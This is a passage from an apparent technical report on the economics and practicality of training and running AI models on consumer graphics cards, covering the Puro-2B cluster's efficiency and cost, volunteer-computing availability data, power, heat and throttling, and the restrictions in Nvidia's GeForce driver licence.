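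The MFU figures use a peak of 327 TFLOP/s, which accounts for 72% of the operations being in FP8 and the rest in BF16. *Puro-2B* reports the 73% figure, and the 59% figure is calculated from the same peak. The cards achieved 7% and 6% of the advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second.

These are good results by data-center standards. Pedersen and colleagues found an average MFU of 25% in their sample of H100 jobs, although many of those jobs used models that were larger and harder to run efficiently.

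Four times as many cards made training 3.2 times as fast. The batch stayed the same size, so each card had a quarter as much text to process between exchanges, while the all-reduce took about as long as before. *Puro-2B* attributes the lower speed per card to this. The estimates in the last two rows suggest that about a third of the decline came from idle cards rather than from the links, because the pipelines were longer and fewer small batches passed through them. The all-reduce estimate assumes that 96 cards get the same bandwidth as the 24 in the test and that none of the exchange overlaps with computation.

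On the same assumptions, the software limits would have added half a second to each update, or 4% of the update time on 24 cards and 12% on 96. For a model this small, the limits would slow training somewhat but not prevent it.

### What the run cost

*Puro-2B* puts the cost of the full run at about $6,900. The $5,090 in its title refers to a shorter version, which processed half as much text in the second phase. That version cost $4,400 and scored slightly higher on average than Qwen2-1.5B, an Alibaba model from 2024. The full run came close to the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B.

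These sums cover only the hours when the final run was active. They leave out preparing the data, trial runs, failed runs, storage, networking and salaries. The hourly rates also have different bases:

| Card | Price per hour | What the price represents | BF16 rating per dollar, H200 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $0.31 | The team's hardware and electricity, spread over five years | 2.7 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $1.89 | Public rental price | 1.1 |
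| H200 | $4.00 | Public rental price | 1 |
| A100 | $1.79 | Public rental price | 0.7 |

Unlike a rental price, the RTX 5090's price doesn't cover the owner's profit, staff, building or unrented hours. It also assumes that the cards work every hour for five years, and at half that use the cost per working hour nearly doubles. The team chose this method because Nvidia's licence terms keep the RTX 5090 off most public rental platforms. Some private providers told the team that they charge about the same, which gives the estimate some support, but *Puro-2B* doesn't name the providers.

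A rough estimate suggests that most of the 2.7-fold advantage comes from comparing owned RTX 5090s with rented H100s. Schultheis and Alistarh put the price of an H100 at $30,000, or $0.68 per hour over five years. Its share of the server and electricity adds $0.31, for a total of about $1 per hour. At that cost, the H100 is about a third cheaper than the RTX 5090 per unit of BF16 rating. But the RTX 5090s averaged about 62% utilization over the whole run, and if H100s reached 40% on the same model, the cost per useful operation would be about equal. H100 prices vary, though, and servers for them cost more.

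The same problem affects the comparison with other models. *Puro-2B* estimates that Qwen2-1.5B cost $84,000 to train, 12 times as much as its own run. For models with no published training time, it assumes H100s at $3.25 an hour and 70% MFU. Under the same assumptions, the Puro-2B run would have cost about $22,000. Cheaper card-hours therefore account for a factor of about three in the cost difference. The remaining factor of about four comes from using less computation, mainly because the team trained on far fewer tokens.

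For a university group, rental prices may still be the relevant comparison. A group that already owns RTX 5090s can train a useful small model for a few thousand dollars' worth of machine time, whereas renting H100s would cost several times as much. But a group without the cards would have to acquire them, and at the team's own rate, 12 servers cost about $1.3 million over five years. The investment firm Yanfu provided the computing resources for this run.

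### Larger models

A model with 2 billion parameters is an easy case for gaming cards. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 32 gigabytes, so two cards can hold it with room for activations. *Puro-2B* makes no claim about larger models and warns that they would need a new plan for memory and communication.

With plain data parallelism, slow links would take up the same share of training time for a larger model, because doubling the parameters doubles both the gradients in the all-reduce and the arithmetic per token. But a larger model no longer fits on one or two cards, so the cards have to exchange other data as well as gradients.

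A model with 32 billion parameters needs 512 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, which takes at least 16 RTX 5090s or seven H100s. If 24 RTX 5090s each store a share of the model, then for every small batch each card has to collect all 64 gigabytes of 16-bit parameters in the forward pass, collect them again in the backward pass, and send its gradients. At 19.93 GB/s, this takes about 9 seconds. That is longer than the arithmetic, which takes 6.6 seconds at 238 TFLOP/s for a small batch of 8,192 tokens, the size used for Puro-2B. Eight H100s in one server could make the same exchanges over NVLink in half a second, compared with about 4 seconds of arithmetic at 40% MFU.

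Pipeline parallelism would move much less data. But with 16 cards in a pipeline and 32 small batches per update, the cards would be idle about a third of the time. Engineers can shorten the idle time by using more small batches, which means either more data per update or fewer copies of the model training in parallel.

LLMQ can train a model of this size on four RTX 4090s by keeping most of it in main memory, but training it from scratch would take years. Connecting many of these workstations would again require exchanging gradients over a network, and a home internet connection is far slower than the InfiniBand in the Puro-2B cluster.

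Mixture-of-experts models would probably be even harder to train, because the cards also have to send tokens to experts on other cards, which Puro-2B's design did not require. Even on chips with NVLink, this exchange could take more than half of DeepSeek-V3's training time before optimization.

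## Idle time: how many hours a home machine can give

A graphics card reaches the speeds in the previous sections only while it is working, and most cards in homes are idle for most of the day. Estimates of consumer computing power often confuse three amounts of time: the hours a machine is on, the hours its owner uses the graphics card, and the hours the card is free and the owner has agreed to lend it. If someone leaves a PC on for ten hours and plays games for one, they could lend the card for the other nine, but only by installing a program that accepts outside work.

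An idle graphics card adds nothing to the computing power AI uses today. But anyone who wants to pool home machines would have to rely on their idle hours, since few people would lend a card while playing a game.

### The 30 gigawatts of Fortnite players

Tim Sweeney's figure of up to 30 gigawatts for Fortnite players assumes 350 watts to 1 kilowatt per console or PC, according to Traders Union's *Tim Sweeney calculates Fortnite community has 30 gigawatts of computing power*. At that wattage, 30 gigawatts corresponds to 30 to 86 million machines. Zuhair counts 110 to 120 million monthly players and notes that the 30 gigawatts cover the whole player base, not the machines running at one time.

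Only a small fraction of Fortnite's more than 250 million registered accounts are in use at once. In February 2019, a record 10.7 million people logged on for a concert inside the game (Reints, 2019, *Epic Games CEO Tim Sweeney Wants His Company to Be the Gaming*). Even if all 10.7 million had used machines in Sweeney's range, they would have drawn a total of 4 to 11 gigawatts.

Far fewer people play at an average moment than at a record peak. Epic Games (2026) counted 6.65 billion hours of play on PCs through its store in 2025, including 3.87 billion in its own games, such as Fortnite. Dividing the total by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 760,000 people playing at an average moment, or 1.1% of the store's 67 million monthly users. The average monthly user played for 16 minutes a day. If Fortnite's players on all devices play as much, about 1.3 million are playing at an average moment,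 and their machines draw roughly 0.5 to 1.3 gigawatts.

The store's figures leave out consoles and games from other stores, so 16 minutes understates how much these people play. But even someone who plays for three hours every day isn't using the graphics chip for games seven-eighths of the time.

Steam, the largest PC game store, set records in October 2026 of 43.5 million people logged in at once and 14.4 million playing (Lilly, 2026, *Steam Tops 43 Million Concurrent Players To Smash Another Record*). So even at the busiest time, around 29 million people had Steam open without playing. Most of their graphics chips were probably close to idle, though many are too small or too old for much AI work.

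### How many hours volunteers lend

The best data on how many hours people lend their computers come from volunteer computing, in which scientists use the machines for free. One of the largest projects, SETI@home, searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. It ran on BOINC, a program that accepts work from many scientific projects and records when it is allowed to compute.

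Anderson and Fedak, in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, analyzed the 331,785 computers that were active in SETI@home in February 2006. They started from the speed each computer reached in a short benchmark, then multiplied by the average share left after each loss:

| Loss | Share left | TFLOP/s left |
|---|---|---|
| None (benchmark speed of all computers) | | 535 |
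| Computer is off | 81% | 433 |
| Owner's settings don't allow work | 84% | 364 |
| Other programs use the processor | 90% | 327 |
| Owner also supports other projects | 92% | 300 |
| Two computers do each task, as a check | 50% | 150 |

The project's sustained rate was even lower, at 95.5 TFLOP/s, or 18% of the benchmark total. Anderson and Fedak don't explain the remaining difference, but part of it may arise because their calculation treats the losses as independent.

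The largest loss in the table comes from running each task twice to check the result. A stranger's computer can return a wrong result because of a fault or because its owner is cheating, so the project gave each task to two people and compared the answers. BOINC has since reduced this loss by checking computers with a good record only occasionally, which brings the number of copies per task close to one (Anderson, 2019, *BOINC*).

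Kondo, Andrzejak and Anderson (2008), in *On Correlated Availability in Internet-Distributed Systems*, logged when 112,268 SETI@home computers, 81% of them in homes, were free. The processor was available 62% of the time on average, or about 15 hours a day. Over 40% of the computers were available at least 80% of the time, while the rest were spread almost evenly between 0% and 80%. In western Europe, availability fell by about a fifth at night, perhaps because people turned their computers off. In the eastern Americas, it dipped slightly during the working day.

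Both studies measured the main processor, not the graphics chip. About 72% of SETI@home's participants let it run while they were using the computer, but a background task that gets only leftover processor time is hardly noticeable. An AI model that fills a graphics card's memory would disrupt a game much more. This would probably lower the 62% only slightly, because people play for so few hours.

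A bigger problem is that these people were volunteers, who probably left their computers on for longer than the average household does. The data also come from a time when more people had desktops. For volunteers, Anderson estimates 60% for desktops and laptops and 40% for phones and tablets, which BOINC uses only when plugged in and fully charged.

### How long a machine stays free

A machine that is free for 15 hours in one stretch is more useful than one that is free for 15 separate hours. Kondo and colleagues calculated the average length of each computer's free spells, and across computers the mean was 20 hours and the median was 8. Home computers were on for less of the time than the office computers in earlier studies, but their free spells were about five times as long.

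In *Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*, Javadi, Kondo and colleagues extended the records to about 230,000 computers and 102 million free spells. These spells total 57,800 years of processor time, an average of only about 5 hours each. Frequently interrupted computers lower this average because they contribute many short spells.

They then looked more closely at 35,686 computers whose free and busy spells followed no regular pattern, and sorted them into six groups:

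| Computers | Average free spell | Average spell when unavailable | Share of time free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 133 hours | 12 hours | 92% |
| 1,516 | 90 hours | 17 hours | 84% |
| 3,863 | 52 hours | 11 hours | 82% |
| 3,328 | 31 hours | 12 hours | 72% |
| 3,348 | 16 hours | 12 hours | 57% |
| 23,494 | 5 hours | 13 hours | 26% |

Two-thirds of these computers were in the last group, but they supplied only about a third of the free time. Among all 35,686 computers, the longest fifth of the spells contained about 90% of the free hours. A pooling scheme could therefore exclude most of the unreliable machines and keep most of the computing time, provided it could identify those machines in advance.

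Participants also leave permanently. In Anderson and Fedak's data, computers stayed with the project for an average of 91 days. That figure is somewhat too low because it omits computers that were still taking part, but a training run of several months would outlast many of its participants.

### How few people take part

Lost hours reduce the computing power available from volunteers' machines by less than half. Far more is lost because hardly anyone volunteers. Anderson estimated in 2018 that the world had more than 2 billion desktops and laptops, and that a new one had a peak of about 3 TFLOP/s. Multiplying the two gives 6 billion TFLOP/s, but BOINC's projects received only 93,000 TFLOP/s, from about 700,000 devices.

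Studies cited by Anderson suggest that 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part. At 60% availability, that participation rate would give 180 to 360 million TFLOP/s, roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times what the projects received. The estimate assumes that every computer owner hears about volunteer computing and responds like the people in those studies, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

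The devices that did take part also delivered little compared with their ratings. The 93,000 TFLOP/s average out to 0.13 TFLOP/s per device, about 4% of the peak of a new computer. Limited idle time explains only a small part of this gap. Many of the devices were presumably older, and a project needs separate software for each kind of graphics chip.

A cause that people care about can raise participation quickly. Folding@home, which simulates the movement of proteins, grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months when it began studying the coronavirus in 2020. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) put its peak at 1.01 million TFLOP/s, from about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores.

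That figure was an estimate, because the project couldn't see what a volunteer's machine did between receiving a task and returning the result. Zimmerman and colleagues counted the devices that had taken part within three days and assumed a deliberately low speed for each. If the figure refers to 32-bit arithmetic, about 16,000 H100s would match it on paper using their general-purpose units. About 1,000 H100s have the same rating in the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that AI mostly uses, but Folding@home's graphics chips might also have been faster at that kind of work.

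Paying people for their computers' idle time might attract more of them than asking them to donate it to science, especially since volunteers pay for their own electricity. The payment would have to exceed the cost of electricity before the owner earned anything.

### Why interruptions cost more in training

Machines that train one model together have to combine their gradients at every update, so if one becomes unavailable, the others wait. If eight home computers are each free 62% of the time, independently of one another, all eight are free at once only 2% of the time.

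Kondo and colleagues simulated this problem using their records. Each computer had an hour of work and had to wait for all the others every ten minutes. If one became unavailable, the whole job stopped until it came back. Choosing the computers that had been available most often over the previous two months worked much worse once the job needed 300 computers, because one of those chosen was off for almost the entire test week. Choosing computers with similar speeds and similar weekly patterns of availability often made the job finish at least ten times as fast as other methods did.

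Engineers can avoid waiting by bringing in a replacement, but the replacement needs an up-to-date copy of the model. Training software therefore saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, containing the parameters and the optimizer's records. After an interruption, the machines return to the last checkpoint and repeat whatever they did since. Frequent checkpoints take up time, while rare ones mean more repeated work. The best compromise is approximately:

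time between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save one × time between interruptions)

For example, suppose that every machine runs for 20 hours on average before an interruption, that saving a checkpoint takes 10 seconds, and that restarting with a replacement takes two minutes:

| | One machine alone | 96 machines together |
|---|---|---|
| Time between interruptions | 20 hours | 12.5 minutes |
| Best time between checkpoints | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
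| Time spent saving | 0.8% | 8% |
| Time spent repeating work | 0.8% | 8% |
| Time spent restarting | 0.2% | 16% |
| Total loss | about 2% | about a third |

Each machine is interrupted equally often in both columns, but the loss is larger in the second because every interruption stops all 96 machines. If free spells lasted 5 hours instead of 20, the group would be interrupted about every three minutes and would spend most of its time recovering.

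Data parallelism copes better with a machine dropping out if every machine holds the whole model. The remaining machines can skip its contribution and continue with a slightly smaller batch. This doesn't work when the model is split between machines, because the remaining machines don't have the layers that the missing one held.

Slow machines cause a similar loss even when they are never interrupted. In Schultheis and Alistarh's tests, an RTX 4090 was about three times as fast as an RTX 5060 Ti. If the two trained together on equal shares of text, the faster card would spend two-thirds of its time waiting, and the pair would run at about half their combined speed. Giving the slower card less text solves this if its speed is predictable, but that speed is harder to predict when the owner is also using the computer.

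Data centers lose time to interruptions too. In the training run behind the *Beam Model Technical Report*, warming up after restarts lowered the average MFU by about a seventh. That figure excludes any hours when the chips had no job. But a data center can keep spare machines in the same building, connected by the same fast network, and its chips stay on overnight.

### Home internet connections

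Home connections are a further obstacle to joint training, especially since many of them upload much more slowly than they download. For a model the size of Puro-2B, each machine in a large group has to send almost 8 gigabytes per all-reduce. The table compares two home upload speeds with the estimate for the Puro-2B cluster:

| Connection | Time for one all-reduce |
|---|---|
| Home, 20 megabits per second | 53 minutes |
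| Home, 1,000 megabits per second | 64 seconds |
| Puro-2B cluster, 96 cards | 0.4 seconds |

The cluster completed an update every 4.1 seconds, so even with the fast home connection, the cards would be idle more than 90% of the time.

Some training methods reduce the traffic by letting each machine make hundreds of updates before the machines combine their results. At the cluster's pace, 500 updates take about 34 minutes. One exchange over the fast connection would then add only 3% to that time, but one over the slow connection would still take longer than the updates themselves. The copies of the model also diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

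### Independent tasks

Most of these problems disappear when the machines don't need each other's results. Anderson describes volunteer computing as best suited to large numbers of separate jobs, where the total completed matters more than how soon any one finishes. SETI@home needed only about 25 kilobytes of data per hour of processor time. A Folding@home task takes from tens of minutes to a few days, and the machine contacts the server only at the beginning and end.

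The closest equivalent in AI is running a trained model that fits on one card. A 32-billion-parameter model in 4-bit format is a 16-gigabyte download, which takes about 21 minutes at 100 megabits per second and is needed only once. After that, little data has to move. At 6,894 tokens per second, the best speed Knoop and Holtmann measured with a smaller model, an RTX 5090 would generate about 124 million tokens in five idle hours. At roughly four characters per token, that is half a gigabyte of text, which even a slow home connection can upload as fast as the card produces it.

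If a home machine is interrupted, it loses only the answers in progress, and another machine can redo them. Home machines therefore suit bulk jobs such as translating documents or writing training text for other models. They suit chatbots less well, because a user is waiting for the answer when a machine drops out.

Checking the results is harder than it was for SETI@home. Different graphics chips round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. BOINC partly solves a similar problem in physical simulations by sending the copies of a task to computers with the same type of hardware and software, so that correct results match.

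## Power and heat

Anyone who lends an idle graphics card pays for its electricity and has its heat in the room. For the same amount of AI work, a gaming card uses more of both than a data-center chip, because it does less arithmetic per watt:

| Chip | BF16 peak, TFLOP/s | Power limit, watts | TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 575 | 0.36 |
| RTX 4090 | 165.2 | 450 | 0.37 |
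| A100 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 | 600 | 0.84 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 700 | 1.41 |

The RTX 4090's figures come from Schultheis and Alistarh, and the rest come from *Puro-2B*. The 1,979 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA lists for the H200 is the sparse rating.

### Where the gap comes from

By these ratings, the H200 does 3.9 times as much arithmetic per watt as the RTX 5090. The accumulation limit halves the RTX 5090's BF16 rate, which accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 1.9 comes from the design of the chips. Each H200 multiprocessor does eight times as many operations per cycle as one on the RTX 5090 (four times without the limit), so it uses less energy per operation to fetch instructions and data. The H200 also runs at a lower clock speed, and its memory uses less energy per byte delivered.

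The factor of 2 probably overstates the limit's effect on energy use. Without the limit, the Tensor Cores would do twice the work and draw more power, and the card might have to slow down to stay within 575 watts. Data-center chips already slow down for this reason. At the clock speed Nvidia measured under constant load, an H100's peak is about 730 TFLOP/s, or 1.04 TFLOP/s per watt. If the RTX 5090 can hold its rated speed, the real gap in FLOP/s per watt between the two is closer to a factor of 3.

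Utilization can close the rest of the gap. The RTX 5090s in the first part of the *Puro-2B* run each did 238 trillion useful operations per second, or at least 0.41 trillion per watt. An H100 does about 0.35 trillion per watt in BF16 at 25% utilization, the average in Nvidia's sample of jobs, and 0.57 trillion at 40%. This comparison favors the gaming cards because they were training a small model mostly in FP8. It also assumes the H100 draws its full 700 watts, but a chip draws less when it spends much of its time waiting for data.

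*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared the energy that different machines used when running trained models to answer the same benchmark questions. The GH200, which combines an H100-class GPU with a processor, used 61% to 77% as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000. This advantage is smaller than the two chips' BF16 ratings suggest, perhaps because memory bandwidth limits much of the work.

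Nvidia's DGX Spark used about as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000 when its memory and the rest of the package were included. It draws far less power but takes much longer. The GPU part of its chip alone used 53% to 62% of the larger card's energy.

The gap almost disappears for some work outside AI. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) reports tests of software that filters particle collisions. The RTX PRO 6000 processed 476 events per joule and a version of the H100 processed 534. The RTX PRO 4000, a smaller workstation card, processed the most, at 581. The H100's large advantage in AI therefore seems to come mainly from its Tensor Cores.

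### One million cards

One million RTX 5090s at full load would draw 575 megawatts. About 212,000 H200s would match their combined BF16 peak and draw 148 megawatts. Neither figure includes the equipment around the chips.

In a home PC, the processor, memory and fans might draw another 100 watts during AI work, and the power supply loses about a tenth of what it takes from the wall. That brings the total to roughly 750 watts.

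Based on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a data center at peak load draws 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips alone. This is the product of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for network switches and other computing equipment, and 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses. Yang and Armour cite a lower figure from Google, whose AI services use about 1.7 times as much energy as the active chips alone.

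| | One million RTX 5090s | H200s with the same BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cards or chips alone | 575 MW | 148 MW |
| With the rest of the system | about 750 MW | about 250 to 360 MW |

Including the whole system reduces the gap from a factor of 3.9 to between 2 and 3. The gap would widen again in hot weather, because an air conditioner uses roughly another 250 watts to remove the heat from one such PC. In winter, the heat can replace some of the home's heating.

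The overhead also matters for the comparison with Fortnite players at the start of this report. Using an overhead factor of 2.5, Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load. That implies about 12 gigawatts for the chips alone, so the earlier figure of more than 10 gigawatts probably leaves out the rest of the data center. Tim Sweeney's figure of 30 gigawatts also covered whole machines, so the two totals are nominally about the same.

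### Wiring, heat and noise

A common household circuit in the US supplies 15 amps at 120 volts, or 1,800 watts. The usual rule for equipment that runs for hours is to use no more than 80% of that, or 1,440 watts. A European circuit of 16 amps at 230 volts supplies about 3,700 watts.

A PC with one RTX 5090 can easily run on either circuit. With two cards, it draws about 1,400 watts, nearly all that the US circuit can supply. A workstation with four RTX 4090s, like the one Schultheis and Alistarh used, would need about 2,100 watts at full load, too much for the US circuit. The eight cards in one of the *Puro-2B* servers have a combined power limit of 4,600 watts, too much for either circuit.

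A PC may not be able to power a second graphics card. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*, a system with one RTX 5090 needs a 1,000-watt power supply, compared with 650 watts for an RTX 5070. The PC builder Puget Systems warns that two RTX 5090s may need more power than traditional power supplies can provide, and that the added heat is also a problem.

Almost all the electricity a PC uses ends up as heat in the room. At 750 watts, a PC gives off half as much heat as a typical 1,500-watt space heater, and a training run would keep it on day and night. Gamers already tolerate this kind of heat for a few hours. SlashGear's *How Much Power The Nvidia RTX 5090 Can Actually Pull* reports that the card averaged 559 watts in a test with a demanding game. The fans also have to run the whole time, and their noise is a bigger nuisance in a bedroom than in a data center.

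### What a day of training costs

A PC drawing 750 watts for 24 hours uses 18 kilowatt-hours. The cost depends heavily on where the owner lives. Knoop and Holtmann give an average commercial price of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour in the US and about $0.40 for businesses in Germany and Italy. US households pay closer to $0.20, roughly twice what industrial users pay.

The table compares a day's electricity with the cost of renting the same BF16 peak at the hourly prices in *Puro-2B*:

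| One day of an RTX 5090's BF16 peak | Cost |
|---|---|
| Electricity at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour | $2.20 |
| Electricity at $0.20 | $3.60 |
| Electricity at $0.40 | $7.20 |
| Renting part of an RTX PRO 6000 | $19 |
| Renting part of an H200 | $20 |
| Renting part of an A100 | $29 |

For someone who already owns the card, training at home is therefore much cheaper than renting. Buying the card at its launch price of $1,999 and using it for five years would add $1.10 a day. Renting an H200 to do the same useful work would cost about $30, if the H200 reached 40% utilization and the home card reached 60%.

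On electricity alone, however, the data center is cheaper. The fraction of an H200 that provides the same peak needs about 360 watts, including Epoch AI's overhead figure. That electricity costs about $1 a day at the commercial price, compared with $3.60 for the US household.

Electricity also makes up a larger share of the total cost of a gaming card than of a workstation or server accelerator. Yang and Armour compared four workstation and server platforms at the speed of one RTX PRO 6000. The accelerators cost $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand, and their electricity cost $500 to $1,700 a year. At the same electricity price, running a PC with an RTX 5090 nonstop would cost about $1,300 a year, two-thirds of the card's launch price.

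At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, someone who rents out a card must earn $0.15 an hour to cover its electricity. At $0.40, they must earn $0.30, which is almost as much as the total cost of $0.31 that *Puro-2B* estimated for an hour on one of its cards, including the hardware.

Running a trained model takes little electricity per token if the card handles many requests at once. At 6,894 tokens per second, the best speed that Knoop and Holtmann measured, an RTX 5090 at its power limit would use 23 watt-hours per million tokens, which would cost about half a cent at the household price. Small batches are far less efficient. Yang and Armour found that a server with eight H100s used 6.6 times as much energy per token on average when it handled one request at a time, as a home chatbot does. Throughput fell 11-fold, but power fell only 1.5-fold.

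### Throttling

A chip slows down when it reaches its power limit (power throttling) or its temperature limit (thermal throttling). For the RTX 5080, the temperature limit is 88 °C, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080*. Slowing down works well because of how power depends on clock speed:

power ≈ constant × voltage² × clock speed

A higher clock speed also needs a higher voltage, so power rises much faster than speed. If voltage rose in proportion to clock speed, power would rise with the cube of the speed, and lowering the power limit by 30% would reduce speed by only 11%. The actual power savings are smaller because memory and idle circuits also draw power. Even so, limiting an RTX 5090 to about 400 watts reduces its heat and noise while keeping most of its speed.

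Professional hardware throttles too. In Schultheis and Alistarh's matrix multiplication test, the L40S and the DGX Spark fell 25% to 30% short of their ratings, probably because of heat or power limits. The gaming cards reached their ratings. They are probably less prone to throttling in training because the accumulation limit reduces the load on their Tensor Cores.

### Laptops

Laptop chips have much lower power limits than the desktop cards they share names with. The laptop RTX 5090 is rated at up to about 1,800 trillion sparse FP4 operations per second, almost the same as the 1,801 trillion PC Gamer lists for the desktop RTX 5080. But the laptop chip gets at most about 175 watts, compared with the desktop card's limit of 360 watts, so it is unlikely to sustain the clock speed used to calculate its rating when all its arithmetic units are busy.

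Running on battery lowers the limit further. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an unplugged laptop with an RTX 4050. The GPU has a limit of 75 watts, but it drew only about 34. Speed held steady at 132 tokens per second and the chip never got hotter than 70 °C, so heat wasn't the cause. Twenty long answers used 12% of the battery, a rate that would empty it in about 45 minutes.

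### Phones

Phones have no fans, so they can't get rid of heat quickly enough to sustain their top speed. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran the same language model on two phones, generating 20 answers in a row on each. The iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its peak speed within three answers and settled near 24 tokens per second. The Galaxy S24 Ultra lost only about 15%, but it started slower and ended near 10 tokens per second.

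Training a model on a phone can take hours, and the phone can run well below its initial speed for most of that time. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) describes adapting a 3-billion-parameter model to individual users on an iPhone 17 Pro by training a small number of added parameters. Runs took two to seven hours. Training speed fell from 166 tokens per second to between 83 and 89. Half of the drop came within about six minutes, and the phone stayed slow for the rest of the run.

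After training stopped, the phone regained almost all of its speed within six minutes, so Geyko and colleagues tried adding pauses. Every schedule they tested completed fewer training steps per hour than continuous training. Alternating ten minutes of training with two minutes of rest, for example, completed 11% to 12% fewer. The phone was already using as much power as it could shed as heat, and the faster bursts after each rest probably used more energy per step.

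At its sustained speed, the phone did about 1 trillion useful operations per second, counting about 4 operations per parameter per token for this kind of training. Matching one of the RTX 5090s in the *Puro-2B* run would take more than 200 such phones, and they would be less energy-efficient. Training added about 4 watts to the phone's power use, so it did 0.26 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with at least 0.41 trillion for the RTX 5090. A full battery was enough to train on about 1.3 million tokens. In the longest run on battery power, the phone shut down a little over halfway through.

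## Driver licences and closed devices

A graphics card can't run AI software without a driver, the program that passes other programs' instructions to the chip. People who buy a GeForce card own the card but only get a licence to use Nvidia's driver, and that licence doesn't allow its use in data centers. Makers of consoles and phones have more direct control, because their devices only run programs they allow.

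### How a software licence can restrict a card

Most AI software for Nvidia cards uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on its chips. The driver contains the lowest layer of CUDA, which reserves memory on the card and starts each program. Nvidia has published part of the driver as open source, but CUDA also needs a part that remains closed. *Puro-2B* had to modify both parts to remove the limits on transfers between its cards.

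In an older licence text that is still on its website, Nvidia distinguishes between the hardware it sells and the software it only licenses. Companies lose much of their control over a product when they sell it. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company can't use its patents to restrict what buyers do with a product it has sold them. But copying software still requires permission, and installing a driver makes a copy. Nvidia can attach conditions to that permission that affect how people use cards they own.

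Keeping an old driver avoids new licence terms only temporarily. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of AI computer seller Lambda, argues that drivers released before a licence change stay under the old terms. But those drivers don't work with cards that came out later, such as the RTX 5090.

### The clause against data centers

Nvidia revised the GeForce licence on 30 November 2017, according to a machine-translated notice from Sakura Internet, a large Japanese hosting company, published by TechPowerUp. The new clause excluded "datacenter deployment" except for blockchain processing, the computation behind cryptocurrencies. *Nvidia Revokes GeForce Driver License For Use In Data Centres* (Farhan, 2017) reported the change on 27 December. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) describes a stored copy of the licence dated 31 December that still lacked the clause, so both versions were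 probably online for a while.

Data-center cards already cost far more than gaming cards. A GTX 1080 Ti, a top gaming card at the time, cost $699, while a Tesla V100, Nvidia's best data-center card, cost more than $9,000. The V100 was about 20 times as fast in 64-bit arithmetic, but AI rarely needs that much precision. A technician at a medical research institute told The Register that much of the institute's data didn't need it either.

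Nvidia told The Register that it had never designed GeForce cards for data centers, where machines run around the clock in tightly packed racks. Its data-center products came with technical support, a guaranteed supply of the same model and a warranty that covered such use. Nvidia said it wanted to discourage "misuse" of GeForce cards in large commercial installations.

These differences are real, but they don't fully explain the clause. Nvidia allowed cryptocurrency mining, which also runs cards day and night in crowded racks. The company also didn't need a new licence term to avoid paying for cards that failed in data centers, because the warranty on its own cards had excluded such use since at least July 2016. Protecting sales of the more expensive chips is a better explanation for a ban that covered AI but not mining. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, published by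 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, argues that chip makers generally have this incentive.

### The agreement now in force

Nvidia's current driver agreement dates from 25 February 2025. These are the terms that matter most for AI work on GeForce cards:

| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | Allows people to install the driver for their own use on equipment they own or lease |
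| 2.6 | Forbids bypassing technical limits in the software |
| 2.7 | Forbids renting out the software or using it for commercial hosting |
| 2.8 | Limits GeForce software to cards that the user owns, and excludes data centers |
| 3 | Lets a university give its students and staff access over a secure network |
| 7 | Ends the licence automatically after any breach |
| 8 | Requires users to give Nvidia information to check that they comply |
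| 19 | Lets Nvidia enforce a term later even if it hasn't done so before |

For GeForce cards, clause 2.8 is narrower than the general permission in clause 1.1, because leasing a card isn't enough to qualify. The newer text no longer includes the blockchain exception, which remains in the older text on Nvidia's website.

The agreement doesn't define "datacenter". When The Register asked for a definition in 2018, an Nvidia spokesperson said there were many types, typically larger installations, often with racks of servers, that gave many users access to always-on cards. The spokesperson added that Nvidia didn't intend to prohibit non-commercial or research uses "that do not operate at data center scale". This helps little in borderline cases, because it doesn't specify how large that scale is.

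The spokesperson's assurance to researchers is also not part of the contract, so a university that relies on it depends on Nvidia's goodwill. Under clause 18, the written agreement replaces all earlier communications, and only a signed document can change it.

### What different owners may do

| Who uses the GeForce cards | Owns the cards | In a data center | Commercial hosting | Position under the licence |
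|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gamer at home | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
| A university with a server room | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably tolerated |
| A company renting out servers | The company does, its customers don't | Usually | Yes | Not allowed |
| A paid network of home PCs | The PC owners do | No | Probably | Doubtful |

A gamer may train or run any model on a card at home, because the relevant clauses restrict where the card is and who uses it, but not what it calculates. It is less clear whether the gamer may charge for the results. Selling translations made with a local model probably doesn't count as providing "commercial hosting services", but selling other people access to the model might.

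A university server room fits much of Nvidia's informal description of a data center because its servers stand in racks, stay on all the time and serve many users. In a forum post, Lambda argued that a small rack in an office isn't a data center but a warehouse full of servers is. Most university clusters fall between the two. In practice Nvidia has been lenient. Fortune (2018) reported the company's position that most academic projects are too small to count, and an Nvidia spokesperson repeated this assurance to researchers in 2021. The 96 cards used for Puro-2B filled 12 servers, which could count as either research or data-center scale.

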